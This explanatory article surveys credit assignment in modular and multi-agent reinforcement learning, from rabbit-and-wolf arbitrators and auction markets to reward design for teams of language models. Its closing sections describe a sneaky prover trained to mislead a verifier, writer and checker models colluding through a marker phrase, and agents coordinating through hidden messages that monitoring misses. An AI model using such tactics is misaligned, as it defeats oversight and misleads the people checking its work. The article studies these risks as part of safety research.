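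Splitting an agent up can greatly reduce the number of states each part has to handle. The full game has about $10^{28}$ states, but a fruit sub-agent needs only the player's position, which has 76 possible values. Two deep Q-networks that learned from the whole screen stopped improving at a score near 20, while the maximum averages 37.5. The split agents did considerably better, although they also benefited from a designer dividing the task for them.

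Among the split agents, sub-agents that assumed the arbitrator would choose their preferred actions scored highest with $\gamma = 0.4$, where attractors are rare. They scored very badly with $\gamma = 0.9$. Sub-agents that learned the value of the arbitrator's policy came close to the best score even at 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added noise to the rewards, short-sighted sub-agents could no longer detect distant fruit, and learning the value of the arbitrator's policy worked best.

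The proof requires every sub-agent to see the full state, but Pac-Boy's sub-agents don't. A ghost sub-agent sees only the player and one ghost, so it cannot predict where the arbitrator will send the player for fruit. It therefore can't rely on the player to dodge the ghost, and it becomes too cautious. Local learning may then fail to converge.

The sub-agents must also discount the future equally. Suppose sub-agent 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and sub-agent 2 has 0.9, and the agent can earn a reward of 4 for sub-agent 1 or, one step later, a reward of 3 for sub-agent 2. Three steps before the choice, the options are worth $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$ and $3 \times 0.9^4 \approx 1.97$, so the agent plans to wait for the 3. When it has to choose, they are worth 4 and 2.7, so it takes the 4. No single learner with a fixed discount factor would reverse its plan like this.

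### Modules from different authors

Adding values also assumes that a unit of one sub-agent's reward is worth as much as a unit of another's. This is automatically true when a designer splits a single reward, but it isn't guaranteed when a programmer combines finished modules by different authors. Multiplying all of a module's rewards by 10 leaves its own best policy unchanged, so its author had no reason to prefer one scale over the other.

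Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a rabbit that has one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. Suppose the food lies next to the wolf and the modules report these values:

| Move | Food module | Wolf module | Sum | Sum with food values × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the food | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Away | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 6.9 |

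Rescaling the food module's rewards leads the rabbit to the wolf. Simpkins and Isbell instead tested multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10. An agent that summed its modules' Sarsa values then settled at a clearly lower combined score for food and safety.

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argue that no way of combining the modules' values can fully solve the problem. They treat modules as voters and actions as candidates, and apply the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting rule meets a short list of reasonable demands. In Simpkins and Isbell's summary, the demands on an arbitrator are:

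- **Universality:** it can handle any set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers an action, the arbitrator selects it.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** preferences between two actions do not depend on whether a third is available.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one module's values by a constant does not change the choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no module gets its way every time.

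With three or more actions, the argument goes, no arbitrator can satisfy all five.

### How much does Arrow's theorem rule out?

Adding up values meets every requirement except scale invariance, so the argument is convincing only where scale invariance is a reasonable requirement. It isn't reasonable when one designer made the modules by splitting one reward, because the scale then carries information, such as that meeting a wolf is ten times as bad as missing a meal. An arbitrator that ignored this information would make worse decisions.

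The demand is reasonable for modules by different authors, but scaling alone does not produce the impossibility when all values are positive, because an arbitrator could multiply the modules' values instead of adding them. In the table above, the products are 0.08 for moving towards the food and 0.54 for moving away. Multiplying the food values by 10 raises the products to 0.8 and 5.4, so the arbitrator still chooses moving away.

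The product fails if the zero point is arbitrary as well as the unit. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises all of a module's values equally and leaves its best policy unchanged. If this adds 5 to the wolf module's values, the products become $0.8 \times 5.1 = 4.08$ and $0.6 \times 5.9 = 3.54$, and the rabbit goes to the wolf. The impossibility therefore depends on both the unit and the zero point being arbitrary. When episodes can end early, the zero point is usually not arbitrary, because a constant bonus per step makes longer episodes more attractive.

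An arbitrator can handle arbitrary units and zero points by rescaling each module's values to run from 0 to 1 before adding them, but this violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. With only the two moves above, each gets a total of 1. Now add a third action, standing still, worth 0 to the food module and 0.1 to the wolf module. Standing still becomes the food module's lowest-valued action, which raises its rescaled value for moving away from 0 to 0.75. Moving away now totals 1.75 and moving towards the food still totals 1, so adding an action that neither module favours has broken the tie.

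Simpkins and Isbell defend the independence condition as protection against modules that misreport their preferences. That defence is weak for modules whose values come from a fixed learning rule, since they don't choose what to report. A designer may reasonably give up this condition, but the agent's behaviour can then change when it gains a useless option.

The universality condition, that the arbitrator must work for modules with any preferences, can also be relaxed. For example, if the actions are speeds and each module ranks them by how close they are to its own preferred speed, then with an odd number of modules, the median of the preferred speeds beats every other speed in a majority vote.

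Even a rule that met all the demands would not determine how much danger a given amount of food is worth. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one module without being worse for another. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* cites a theorem by John Harsanyi, another economist, according to which such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities if they agree about the probabilities. The weights have to come from outside the modules' own rewards.

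### An arbitrator with a reward of its own

Bhat and colleagues proposed that a special module, the "benevolent dictator", set the weights, but did not specify how. Simpkins and Isbell filled this gap with the Arbi-Q algorithm. Its arbitrator is a reinforcement learner whose reward represents the overall goal. In the rabbit's case, it receives 1 for food, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step. The arbitrator's action in each state is to pick a module, and the agent then takes that module's preferred action.

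The arbitrator does not use the modules' values, so their scales cannot affect it. With comparable rewards, Arbi-Q scored about as well as the summing method, and its scores held up when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10. The test somewhat favoured Arbi-Q because the arbitrator's reward was also the score used in the test. Gupta, Anand and colleagues later addressed the same problem for modules with deep neural networks in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

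Delegation brings back the weakness of recommendations. In the example with L, R and M, the arbitrator can hand control to sub-agent 1 and get L, or to sub-agent 2 and get R, but no sub-agent would choose M, so the agent gets 10 instead of 12. Arbi-Q is less suited to tasks that reward compromise than to tasks where one concern matters at a time, such as escaping when the wolf is near and eating when it isn't.

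The arbitrator may also have to learn about the full state, which splitting the task into modules was supposed to avoid. On a 5-by-5 grid, the positions of the rabbit, food and wolf give 15,625 states, while each module deals with 625. The arbitrator still has less to learn than a single agent would, because it chooses between two modules rather than four moves.

### Buying the right to act

None of these designs lets sub-agents choose what to report. If one did, sub-agent 1 could claim that L was worth 13, the arbitrator would pick L, and sub-agent 1 would get 10 instead of 6. A sub-agent that learned to report whatever brought it the most reward would learn to exaggerate. Charging sub-agents for their influence is one way to prevent this.

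John Holland's 1985 bucket brigade was an early market of this kind. Sub-agents bid for the right to act on the current state, and the winner paid its bid to the previous winner. A sub-agent that set up a good opportunity therefore earned money from the one that used it, and reward at the end of a long chain gradually reached the beginning. In the 1990s, Eric Baum observed that the best bid for an action should equal its optimal Q-value, and built a system called Hayek that removed sub-agents when they ran out of money.

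In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Chang, Kaushik and colleagues say they know of no earlier proof that such bidding serves the overall goal when sub-agents compete. One problem is that a sub-agent that pays its own bid gains by bidding less than the opportunity is worth. They therefore use a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A sub-agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can't gain by bidding more or less than the true value. Bidding more can only make it win at a price above that value, and bidding less can only make it lose when the price would have been lower than that value.

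At each step, the winner performs its one action and sells the resulting state to the next winner. Its profit is

$$U_t = \underbrace{r_t + \gamma\, b_{t+1}^{\text{highest}}}_{\text{what it earns}} - \underbrace{b_t^{\text{second}}}_{\text{what it pays}},$$

where $b_t$ stands for bids at step $t$. Losers earn and pay nothing. Each sub-agent tries to increase only its own profit on the current step.

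If the sub-agents knew that winning was worth the optimal Q-value of their action, honest bidding would be best whatever the others did, and the sub-agent with the best action would always win. In the actual market, what winning is worth depends on what later sub-agents bid. Chang and colleagues prove a weaker result for this case, that all sub-agents bidding their optimal Q-values is a Nash equilibrium. If the task has a fixed last step, this is also the only equilibrium that remains after repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. On the last step, winning is worth just the reward, so honest bidding is safe there, and the argument then extends backwards to each earlier step.

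### Bubbles, bad equilibria and clones

Under the second-price rule, the winner at one step can pay less than the previous winner receives. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 8 and the second-best is worth 3. The winner pays 3, but the previous winner receives the highest bid, 8. The winner could also bid 100, since it would still pay 3. The previous sub-agent would then learn that reaching this state brings in 90 (at $\gamma = 0.9$), and the agent would seek out the state for a value it doesn't have. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

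Their solution is to give every sub-agent a clone with the same action. The clone also values winning at 8, so the highest and second-highest bids are both 8 at the honest equilibrium, and each winner pays exactly what the previous one receives. Profits fall to zero, and the profit equation becomes

$$b_t = r_t + \gamma\, b_{t+1}.$$

This is the standard equation for optimal values in a Markov decision process. The market's local payments produce the same values that a single learner would compute for the whole task.

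Learners may not reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. If winning is worth 1 to one sub-agent and 2 to another, it is also an equilibrium for the first to bid 100 and the second to bid 0. The first wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win, so the worse action wins indefinitely. Chang and colleagues argue that clones add enough competition to discourage this, but a pair of clones could in principle also settle on bids of 100 and 0. That cannot last if clones share parameters, as they did in at least one of the experiments, because both clones would bid 100 and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1.

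The experiments support the theory in small tasks. In a corridor with a reward of 0.8 at the far end, markets without clones failed to learn the best policy. In these markets, sub-agents that paid their own bids learned to offer almost nothing, so no money reached the start of the corridor. With clones, the best-performing version paid the previous winner the second-highest bid, which keeps payments equal even when the clones' bids vary randomly.

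In a larger task, the market chose among ready-made skills to open a door and reach a green goal. When Chang and colleagues moved the reward to a blue goal, the market adapted significantly faster than a single learner choosing among the same skills. Fewer of the market's neural-network weights changed, and those that did changed less, which suggests that the market could replace one decision without disturbing the others. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues then set out to define this kind of independence formally in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021).

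Like contracts between independent agents, these auctions need enforced payments, which are easy to arrange inside one program. The weak point is still learning the right equilibrium, because the theorems establish which bids are stable but not that independent learners will reach them.

A 2026 descendant of the bucket brigade passes back shares of the reward itself. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), agents act in turn, and credit travels backwards when the episode ends. With $r_t$ for the reward on turn $t$ and $b_t$ for a share between 0 and 1 that comes from bidding, the value that reaches turn $t$ and the credit its agent keeps are

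$$v_t = r_t + b_{t+1} v_{t+1}, \qquad \text{credit}_t = (1 - b_t)\, v_t.$$

Suppose three agents take one turn each, and only the last turn brings a reward, which is 1. Each agent keeps half of what it receives and passes the rest to the agent before it. The last agent keeps 0.5, the second 0.25 and the first 0.125, and the remaining 0.125 is left over because there is no earlier agent to receive it. A high bid cannot create a bubble, because agents only divide reward that has already arrived. But an early agent receives little when many turns separate its action from the reward, even if that action was decisive.

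### Neurons that maximise their own weights

Sub-agents can be as small as single neurons. In a coagent network, every neuron learns from the same return by REINFORCE, and learning gets noisier as the network grows. *Learning by Competition of Self-Interested Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, 2022) instead gives each hidden unit its own reward. The method, Weight Maximization, uses the old idea that units learn to give large weights to useful signals and to ignore random noise, so the size of a unit's outgoing weights roughly measures its contribution.

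Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the list of a hidden unit's outgoing weights and $\Delta\mathbf{v}$ their change in the current update. The unit's reward is

$$G_{\text{unit}} = \mathbf{v} \cdot \Delta\mathbf{v},$$

and it changes its incoming weights $\mathbf{w}$ by REINFORCE with this number in place of the return. The output unit still learns from the return $G$. Learning runs backwards through the network, because each layer's rewards depend on how the next layer has just changed.

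If an outgoing weight grows from 0.5 to 0.52, the unit's reward is $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$. A change from −0.5 to −0.52 earns the same reward, since a strong negative connection is also useful. For small updates, the reward is half the increase in $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$, the squared length of the vector of outgoing weights. A unit that outputs 0 leaves its outgoing weights unchanged and gets no reward, so it doesn't learn from successes it didn't contribute to.

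Maximising weights serves the network only under what Chung calls the goal alignment condition:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\big(\mathbf{v} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{v}}\, \mathbb{E}[G]\big) \ \propto\ \nabla_{\mathbf{w}}\, \mathbb{E}[G].$$

The expression in brackets is the unit's expected reward, apart from the step size. So the condition requires the same change in incoming weights to raise both the unit's own reward and the network's return fastest. This holds exactly only in special cases, such as piecewise linear networks with piecewise linear rewards. In other cases, an error of order $\|\mathbf{v}\|^2$ builds up from layer to layer, and a unit's objective can move further from the network's as the unit becomes more successful.

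A small network shows where the error comes from. Let a hidden unit output $h = 0$ or $1$, and let the output unit then be right, for a reward of 1, with probability $\sigma(vh)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. By outputting 1 instead of 0, the hidden unit changes the expected reward by $\sigma(v) - \sigma(0)$. Weight Maximization estimates this difference from the slope of the curve at $h = 1$:

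| Outgoing weight $v$ | True contribution | Estimate from the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 6 | 0.498 | 0.015 |

At a weight of 6, the curve has flattened out, so the estimate is about a thirtieth of the true contribution. With several output connections, the slope can have the wrong sign, which makes the unit learn to do harm.

Chung's remedy is weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update. Weight decay also makes the game competitive, because hidden units compete for the limited amount of weight that the receiving units can assign.

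### How well the competing neurons learn

Chung compared the methods on networks with 64 and 32 hidden units. In the multiplexer task, some input bits give the position of the bit that the network must output. The others are standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft. The table gives average returns over all training episodes, so it rewards fast learning as well as good final policies:

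| Training of hidden units | Multiplexer | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight Maximization | 0.81 | 390 | −97 | 111 |
| REINFORCE, shared reward | 0.29 | 164 | −134 | −94 |
| REINFORCE with less exploration | 0.28 | 364 | −112 | −66 |
| Approximate backpropagation, binary units | 0.76 | 421 | −99 | 48 |
| Backpropagation, continuous units | 0.84 | 412 | −92 | 72 |

Weight Maximization beat the shared reward on every task and came close to backpropagation. The second REINFORCE row uses Thomas's method, in which units explore only occasionally. This helped a lot in CartPole but not at all in the multiplexer. Binary units can pass on less information than continuous ones, which probably explains part of the gap to ordinary backpropagation.

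Separate rewards mattered most in large networks. As Chung added hidden units in the multiplexer task, Weight Maximization and backpropagation kept improving. REINFORCE with a shared reward did best at a quarter of the standard size (16 and 8 hidden units) and got worse beyond that.

The predicted misalignment also appeared when a second study, *Unbiased Weight Maximization* (Chung, 2023), left out weight decay. Weight Maximization learned quickly for about a million episodes, then deteriorated as the weights grew. The study's new method measures the slope at a random point between 0 and 1 instead of always at the end. The average slope over that interval is exactly the difference in expected reward between outputting 1 and outputting 0, so the error disappears. The new method worked well at every size tested, from 8 to 96 units per hidden layer, though REINFORCE was still best with 8.

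With this correction, a unit no longer maximises the size of its outgoing weights. On average it receives a difference reward, with an output of 0 as the default action. For a layer of 64 units that feeds 32 others, the correction multiplies the computation needed for the rewards by about 64. Continuous networks trained by backpropagation still learned faster and performed better at the end of training.

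Two newer papers test other alternatives to backpropagation. *Noise-based reward-modulated learning* (2025) trains networks with two and three hidden layers on CartPole and Acrobot, but needs more trials as depth increases. *Diffusing Blame* (2026) replaces backpropagation inside PPO with a method called error diffusion and tests it on simulated physics tasks and a survival game. Standard deep learning systems still use backpropagation, according to *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning methods.

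## Should teams of language-model agents share one reward?

Language models can also work as a team, with one planning, another writing and a third checking the result. Many developers build such teams by giving ready-made models different instructions. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups also trained the members by reinforcement learning, so they had to decide what each model's reward would depend on. Some rewarded every member for the team's result. Others trained only the model in charge, or gave the models opposite rewards.

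### Group-relative training for a team

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's prompt as its observation and its whole response as a single action, even though the model writes the response one word or word fragment at a time. Each model sees only its own prompt and all of them receive the same reward, so the task is a Dec-POMDP, like the team problems with separate observations described earlier.

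Their algorithm, MAGRPO, extends group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train a single model. GRPO needs no critic, because it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. In MAGRPO, every model writes $G$ responses to its own prompt. The first responses of all the models form one joint response, the second responses form another, and so on. If joint response $g$ earns the return $R^{(g)}$, its advantage is

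$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{k=1}^{G} R^{(k)},$$

and model $i$ follows the gradient of

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \hat{A}^{(g)} \ln \pi_i\big(a_i^{(g)} \mid h_i\big),$$

where $a_i^{(g)}$ is its own response and $h_i$ is what it has read and written so far.

Suppose two models produce four joint responses that earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Training then makes each model's part in the first response more likely and its part in the last less likely, even if only one model caused the difference in reward.

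*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies this update as the distributed policy gradient that Peshkin and colleagues studied in 2000, with the group's average as a baseline. The update therefore follows the team's gradient on average, but teammates' responses add noise. Liu and colleagues left out a central critic because it scales poorly to the huge number of possible texts. A later paper, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, reintroduces critics to reduce the noise.

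### Small teams against one larger model

In the coding experiments, one model wrote a helper function and the other wrote the main program, without seeing each other's work. The reward depended on whether the code was well formed and passed its tests, with a bonus if the main program used the helper. Liu and colleagues compared two models of 3 billion parameters with a single model of 7 billion. HumanEval is a standard set of 164 programming problems. Some of them, such as finding the length of a string, leave nothing to divide, so the researchers also assembled CoopHumanEval from problems that split naturally. The table gives the percentage of tests passed:

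| | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| Single model, fine-tuned | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, working in sequence | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| Trained pair, one attempt | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Trained pair, second attempt after error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Training clearly taught the pair to coordinate, but its advantage over a single model is less clear. With one attempt each, the trained pair did worse than the fine-tuned single model on HumanEval and better only on the problems chosen for teamwork. The results in the last row also benefited from error reports, which the single models did not get.

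The trained pairs often divided the work less than one would infer from the scores. In one common pattern, the main program called the helper but also contained a complete solution of its own in case the helper failed. This made the code more robust but duplicated work.

The writing results are weak evidence that two models summarise better than one, despite the larger gap in scores. Two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised the same post, one briefly and the other in detail. After training, the pair scored 94.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 for a single 4-billion-parameter model and at most 23.2 for untrained pairs. The scores came from a simple formula, and only the trained pair had learned from it. The formula checked, for example, whether the longer summary was 1.6 to 3.2 times the length of the shorter one and how many kinds of linking words the summaries used.

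GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but in longer conversations prompts differ by role and turn. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) therefore forms a separate comparison group for each agent and turn. Its accuracy on planning tasks was 96.0% to 99.5%, compared with 14% to 47% for a single-agent baseline. Gains were smaller in coding and mathematics. Whether the roles did better with one shared network or separate networks depended on the task.

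### Dividing the team's reward

Liu and colleagues argue for a shared reward with a small game. Two agents each choose A or B, and the designer wants the highest total. Two ways of splitting the same total lead to different behaviour:

| Actions | Total | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays B | 7 | 3, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Agent 1 plays B, agent 2 plays A | 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 1 |
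| Both play B | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the first split, A is always the better choice, so both agents choose it and reach a total of 10. The second split is a game of Chicken, in which (A, A) is not an equilibrium. The agents end up with a total of 7, or 6 on average if they settle on the equilibrium where both choose at random. A designer can look for a good split, but this gets harder with more agents and longer tasks.

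Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that rewarding only the model whose answer the system uses gives the wrong gradient. Suppose model 1's answers are right 80% of the time and model 2's 60%, and a selector picks one of them. If model 2 learns to sound more convincing and raises its chance of selection by 0.1, its own expected reward rises by 0.06. Model 1's expected reward falls by 0.08 because it is selected less often, so the team's falls by 0.02.

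Signals that measure each model's contribution, such as difference rewards, leave the expected gradient of the team's reward unchanged, so they can help only by reducing noise. In Ben-Gal and Tong's experiment, nine agents learned faster with such a signal than with the plain shared reward and could be trained at twice the learning rate.

Language-model teams are also unusually easy to replay. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that if the record of a run includes every message, tool call, memory read and routing decision, it is the complete state of the system. A program can therefore restart the run at any message, try an alternative and compare the results, much as Moghaddasi's simulator did with fires. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) divides credit more finely, applying separate rewards to the parts of a message that share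 information, ask for it or answer privately.

*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system that trains every agent on one collective advantage, without individual credit, and lets the agents learn their own roles and hierarchy. The paper notes that few other methods give every agent an unmodified shared reward.

### An agent that stops contributing

A shared reward can also produce lazy language-model agents. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this in ReMA, an earlier system for mathematics. Two agents take turns, one planning and commenting and the other carrying out the calculations. Both are the same network with different instructions. Only the final answer earns a reward, and every turn gets the same credit for it.

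Zhang and colleagues blocked the network's attention to one message at a time and measured how much this changed its predictions for the next. Both agents' messages had a substantial effect before training, but the calculating agent's influence fell almost to zero as training went on. It often returned a blank message or repeated the plan, which left the planner to solve the problem alone. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

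| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, trained | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| Two agents, untrained | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| Two agents, trained with ReMA | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Two agents, trained with the new method | 58.4 | 62.5 |

The researchers trace the problem to the way ReMA divides the update from each conversation by its number of turns. Each turn therefore gets a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn conversation, compared with 1/6 in a six-turn conversation. Conversations with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so their successes get more reinforcement per turn.

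This explanation is incomplete because the same division also penalizes short failures more per turn, although the paper states the opposite. The experiments are better evidence. Putting the division back into the new method lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks in that test, for example from 52.3% to 47.9% on a set of Olympiad problems.

Instructing the agents not to give trivial replies helped only a little. The new method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division and adds two rewards. One is for messages that influence what follows, and the other is for discarding earlier work when that makes a correct answer more likely. The agents still learn from the shared result, which matters because a misleading message can also be influential.

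### Training only the orchestrator

Another way to avoid credit assignment is to train only one member of the team. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from Moonshot AI, describes an orchestrator that splits a task into parts, creates sub-agents and has them work in parallel. The sub-agents are earlier versions of the model with frozen parameters, and only the orchestrator learns. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls per task.

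Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is that credit is ambiguous, since the final answer can be right even if some sub-agents did badly, or wrong even if some did well. The second is that training the orchestrator and sub-agents together is unstable. With frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which their replies are part of a fixed environment. But frozen sub-agents can't learn to work better with the orchestrator.

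Even a single learner needed help to discover teamwork. Its reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it could settle into doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. That bonus alone would encourage it to create many useless sub-agents, so the second term rewards completed subtasks. The last term measures the quality of the result. The weights on the first two terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

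Moonshot limited the length of the longest parallel branch instead of the total work. If three sub-agents take 10, 10 and 40 steps, the stage takes 41 steps, including one by the orchestrator. If they split the same 60 steps evenly, the stage takes 21. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to divide the work evenly.

On broad search tasks, the team scored 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and finished up to 4.5 times as fast. These figures come from one company's report on its own model. They support using a trained orchestrator, but a comparison with a single agent can't show whether freezing the sub-agents works better than training them on a shared reward.

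### Instructions are not rewards

The sub-agents in Moonshot's system receive their goals as text, which affects what they do in the current conversation. These goals are not separate rewards, because nothing updates the sub-agents' parameters according to how well they meet them. Training on a reward would make such updates and change how the sub-agents respond in later conversations.

Reports on multi-agent systems often blur the difference between instructing a model and training it on rewards. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses language models that depleted shared resources in simulated fisheries and pastures. Those models were given instructions, not rewards from the game, so such experiments can show how existing models behave but are not evidence about what training on separate rewards would do.

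Training can also combine instructions with rewards. In the next two designs, one network plays opposing roles. The prompt specifies which role to play, and the training program calculates the reward for that role.

### Playing against itself to reason better

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. All three games were zero-sum. The researchers then tested the models on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. The table gives average scores:

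| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The main benefit of opposed rewards is an opponent that improves at the same rate as the learner. A model trained against a fixed opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its progress levelled off once it had found weaknesses to exploit. In self-play, the win rate stayed close to 50%. The gains were much smaller for the two models that had already had further training. Some of self-play's benefit may therefore come from bringing out abilities that the base models had but seldom used.

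To keep training stable, *SPIRAL* tracks a separate average return for each role in each game. Suppose the player who moves first averages +0.4 and the other −0.4. The average over both roles is 0, so with a single baseline, much of each update would reflect who moved first instead of who played well. Subtracting each role's own average removes this noise. Without this correction, the models' written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and the reasoning score dropped from 44% to 40%.

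### Rewarding a model for misleading a checker

Researchers at OpenAI used opposed rewards to make a model's solutions easier to check. In the experiment by Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, a prover solves grade-school mathematics problems and a smaller verifier scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover has one of two roles:

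- The helpful prover earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier.
- The sneaky prover earns the most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.

The verifier learns from the true answers to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its aim therefore conflicts with the sneaky prover's, while the helpful prover benefits when the verifier judges well.

Kirchner and colleagues found that training a prover only to be correct made its solutions accurate but hard to follow. As that training continued, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more slowly and less accurately. With the prover-verifier method, the helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over successive rounds and were eventually as easy to judge as the original model's. The verifiers also became harder to fool, even for new sneaky provers trained separately to attack them.

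The helpful prover gained this clarity but was less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to reduce it by having one model solve the problem and a second model, the translator, rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check. This faithful translator competes with a sneaky one, which is given the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

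The contest stays productive only under certain conditions. Kirchner and colleagues retrain the verifier from the same starting point in every round, using solutions from all the earlier provers, so it learns from old tricks as well as new ones. They end a round when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions look as convincing as the helpful prover's correct ones. Training worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at 1/10,000. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round.

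Training worked less well when the reward put correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky prover) before persuasiveness. The researchers suspect that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

All this evidence comes from one laboratory and problems with known answers. The test of whether people could spot the sneaky prover's mistakes was a pilot study with design flaws, so the results for the helpful prover are more reliable.

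### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with partly different objectives miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

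A shared reward removes conflict between the agents' objectives, because an outcome that is better for one agent is better for all. This works only if someone controls the training of every agent. Assistants owned by two different companies may each serve their owner faithfully and still conflict because the companies want different things.

Language models with a common goal can still fail to coordinate if they follow different conventions. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two models had to clear the road for an emergency vehicle. The researchers trained one on examples of American driving rules, which require moving to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which require moving to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The training used examples instead of a reward. Training the two together on a shared reward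 could give them a common convention, though it might not work with other partners.

A shared reward can also make some kinds of miscoordination worse. Hammond and colleagues list credit assignment among the causes of miscoordination, and the lazy agent in ReMA is an example of this.

Collusion is the main danger when one agent is supposed to check another. If a writer and a checker were both rewarded whenever the checker approved, they would earn the most if the checker approved everything. Rewarding both for a correct verdict is safer but could still fail. The writer might learn to mark its doubtful solutions with a particular phrase, and the checker to look for that phrase. The checker's verdicts would be accurate, but it would not have learned to find mistakes and could easily approve a wrong solution from a different writer. Kirchner and colleagues avoid this by including a writer that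 is rewarded when the checker is wrong.

Separate rewards don't rule out collusion. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives markets as the standard example, and sellers in a market have separate profits. The paper also notes that agents might coordinate through hidden messages that simple monitoring would miss. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and predicting one another, but greater ability could make conflict and collusion worse.
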